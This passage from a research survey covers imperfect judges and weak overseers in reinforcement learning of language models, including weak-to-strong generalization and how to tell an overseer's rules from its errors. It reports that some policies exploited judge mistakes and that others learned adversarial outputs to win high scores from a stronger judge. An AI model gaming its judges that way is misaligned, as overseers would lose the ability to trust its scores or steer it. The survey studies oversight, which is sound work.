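The judge's accuracy mattered even when the policy could not exploit the judge. In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues had judges filter a fixed set of another model's solutions, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the accepted ones. Fine-tuning on the solutions accepted by gpt-oss-20b consistently produced a better model than fine-tuning on those accepted by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which judged with 73% accuracy.

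Other results show that accuracy alone does not determine how well a judge steers a policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that was far more accurate than math-verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judges trained better policies when they gave ratings than when they gave true-or-false verdicts, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate. With gpt-oss-20b as judge, the ratings were less accurate in all four settings. Ratings can help because they distinguish between responses that a binary judge would treat alike, such as eight acceptable ones that differ in quality.

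*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) goes further and claims that training is robust to an inexpensive judge's mistakes. It evaluates policies with three frontier models from different companies, but acknowledges that all the judges could still share biases.

### A few verdicts in the right places

A weak overseer may be able to get a few reliable verdicts from an expert or a slow, careful check. Their value depends heavily on which problems they cover. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with correct answers for 20% of them. Most of the methods they compared used the policy's own majority answer for the rest.

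They measured the value of a correct answer by the distance between the advantages it gives a group of responses and the advantages a majority vote gives. Suppose five of eight responses answer 15, two answer 12 and one answers 9. If 15 is correct, the distance is zero because the majority vote already gives the right advantages. If 12 is correct, the distance is 5.28, close to the maximum of 5.66. If all eight responses are wrong, the distance is 2.83, because knowing the correct answer can stop training from reinforcing 15 but leaves no better response to reinforce. An overseer's knowledge is therefore most valuable when the policy sometimes finds the right answer but usually gives the same wrong one.

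Calculating this distance requires knowing the answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict it. For Qwen3-4B-Base, their method kept the 25% of problems with the most trustworthy majority answers, obtained correct answers for another 20% and discarded the rest. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on logic puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth.

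| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.72% | 4.48% |
| Majority answers only | 32.03% | 26.29% |
| Correct answers for a random 20% | 32.15% | 29.58% |
| Correct answers for the 20% with the largest distance | 34.95% | 71.42% |
| Correct answers for 20% chosen by the classifiers, doubtful problems discarded | 37.07% | 85.33% |
| Correct answers for all problems | 41.14% | 90.17% |

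Providing correct answers for a random fifth of the problems barely improved accuracy in mathematics and did not stop performance from collapsing during training. Using classifiers to choose which problems got answers prevented the collapse and brought accuracy much closer to the level reached with all the answers. Phi-4-mini-instruct, a model from a different developer, did as well in mathematics with answers for a fifth of the problems, chosen this way, as with answers for all of them.

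The full method also discards doubtful problems, so its advantage over random selection does not come from better placement alone. Random selection did better when Wang and colleagues trained only on the problems with correct answers and ignored the majority votes. The run that used the largest distances is a better test of placement, because it treated the other 80% of problems exactly as the random run did. Better placement added about 3 points in mathematics and 42 on the puzzles. But a real overseer could not repeat that run, because it needed all the correct answers to decide which ones to use.

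In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) check one answer per problem. The policy writes eight responses, and software tries to prove the most common answer in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. If the proof succeeds, every response with that answer earns the reward. Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average score across nine benchmarks rose from 23.95% to 35.40%, compared with 35.56% when an answer key provided the rewards. Two other models did at least as well with this method as with an answer key.

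Majority voting without proofs had already raised the first model's score to 32.64%, achieving about three-quarters of the gain from the answer key, so the checks account for roughly the last quarter. The match with the answer key is also less precise than it looks. In one variant, the software rewarded the majority answer even when the proof failed. Under the published formula, this variant is the same as ordinary majority voting, because the majority answer earns the reward whether or not the proof passes. Yet it scored 28.26%, more than 4 points below majority voting, and with Qwen2.5-7B the difference was 7 points. Chance or some undescribed detail of the set-up must have caused these differences, and either could also have affected the comparison with the answer key.

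In the standard version of *JURY-RL*, a rejection gives the policy little information. When a proof fails, the method compares the remaining answers with each other and rewards the more common ones. In the example with five 15s, two 12s and one 9, its formula gives each 12 an advantage of 1.20, the 9 an advantage of −2.26 and each 15 almost zero. The overseer withholds support from 15, the policy's first choice, but training then reinforces 12, its second choice, and pushes the policy away from 9 even if 9 is correct.

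The proof check was a fairly strong overseer, since 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. A much less reliable overseer can help if its judgments are only one input to the decision. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 25% to 39% of the answers accepted by a verifier that used software tools were correct. Using its judgments to weight votes improved on plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but using them to filter out answers made results worse.

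### Supervising a stronger model

*Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when a model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the term in a 2023 paper from OpenAI, in which small language models stood in for human overseers and larger ones for future AI systems. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

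where the ceiling is the score that the strong model reaches with correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 81%, the student has recovered 70% of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 after training on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, with an extra term in the training objective that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers.

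Those experiments used supervised training, in which the labels and their mistakes stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, the policy's responses change, and a weak judge may make more mistakes as a result. In Plesner and colleagues' programming experiment, training with a small judge, which had half as many parameters as the policy, produced at most 53% of the gain from real unit tests before performance declined, while training with a 30-billion-parameter judge produced 93%. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern in medicine, where a judge checked responses against a rubric. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the policy had not met grew from 39% to 65% during training, while a strong judge showed no such trend.

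Rahman and colleagues studied weak supervision using wrong labels that came from the trained model's own mistakes, not from a weak supervisor. One of their results suggests how a model can surpass its supervisor. After they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight graph puzzles, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.0 points. Verdicts on graph puzzles contain no answers to the MATH-500 problems, so the model must have drawn on abilities or habits it already had. Rahman and colleagues conclude that what happens before reinforcement learning largely determines whether weak supervision succeeds.

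If a strong model outperforms its supervisor because it is insensitive to the supervisor's rewards, high accuracy is weak evidence that the supervisor is in control. Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 medical answers, and the base model's tendencies correctly predict 900 of the verdicts. Of the other 100, 60 are mistakes and 40 enforce a rule that the model should not recommend a dose without knowing the patient's weight. A model that disregards all 100 avoids the mistakes but doesn't learn the rule. Accuracy and performance gap recovered would both improve without showing that the rule was lost.

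### Telling intentions from errors

From verdicts alone, a policy can distinguish a rule from random mistakes, because the rule forms a pattern, but it can't distinguish a rule from systematic mistakes. Suppose two overseers issue identical verdicts, both rejecting every answer that omits the units, but one does so deliberately and the other has misread the answer key. With the same prompts and random seed, they will train identical policies. A model that keeps the first overseer's rule but discards the second one's mistake must be relying on something else, such as written instructions or what it learned in pretraining about what people want.

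A policy is more likely to learn a rule that the overseer enforces consistently, even if the rule is a mistake. Egashira and colleagues' policies did not exploit the "python" mistake when the overseer made it only half the time. A policy could likewise ignore a genuine preference that the overseer enforces only half the time, if a competing behaviour always earns the reward.

Even a policy that follows every verdict can fail to do what the overseer intended. In the medical experiment, after training under the strong judge, judges who did not use the rubric still preferred the base model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had learned to satisfy the criteria, but the criteria did not capture what makes a good answer. High scores from a better judge don't guarantee good answers either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained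 by reasoning judges earned high scores from a stronger reference judge by learning to write adversarial outputs.

Researchers could get better evidence by letting overseers revise their quick verdicts after a careful review, with more time or expert help. The researchers could train a policy on the quick verdicts, then test it on new cases where they know the base model's tendency, the overseer's quick verdict and the reviewed one. The table shows what they could infer if the policy matched the reviewed verdict.

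| Quick verdict | Reviewed verdict | Base model's tendency | What agreement with the review would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Accept | Accept | The policy ignored an error, perhaps only because the base model already leaned that way |
| Accept | Accept | Reject | The verdicts moved the policy against its prior |
| Reject | Accept | Reject | The policy inferred what the overseer wanted from something beyond the verdicts and its original tendency |

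When a student is more accurate than its supervisor, the gain comes mainly from cases like those in the first row. Evidence of steering has to come from cases like those in the second row, and evidence that a model has understood an intention has to come from cases like those in the third.
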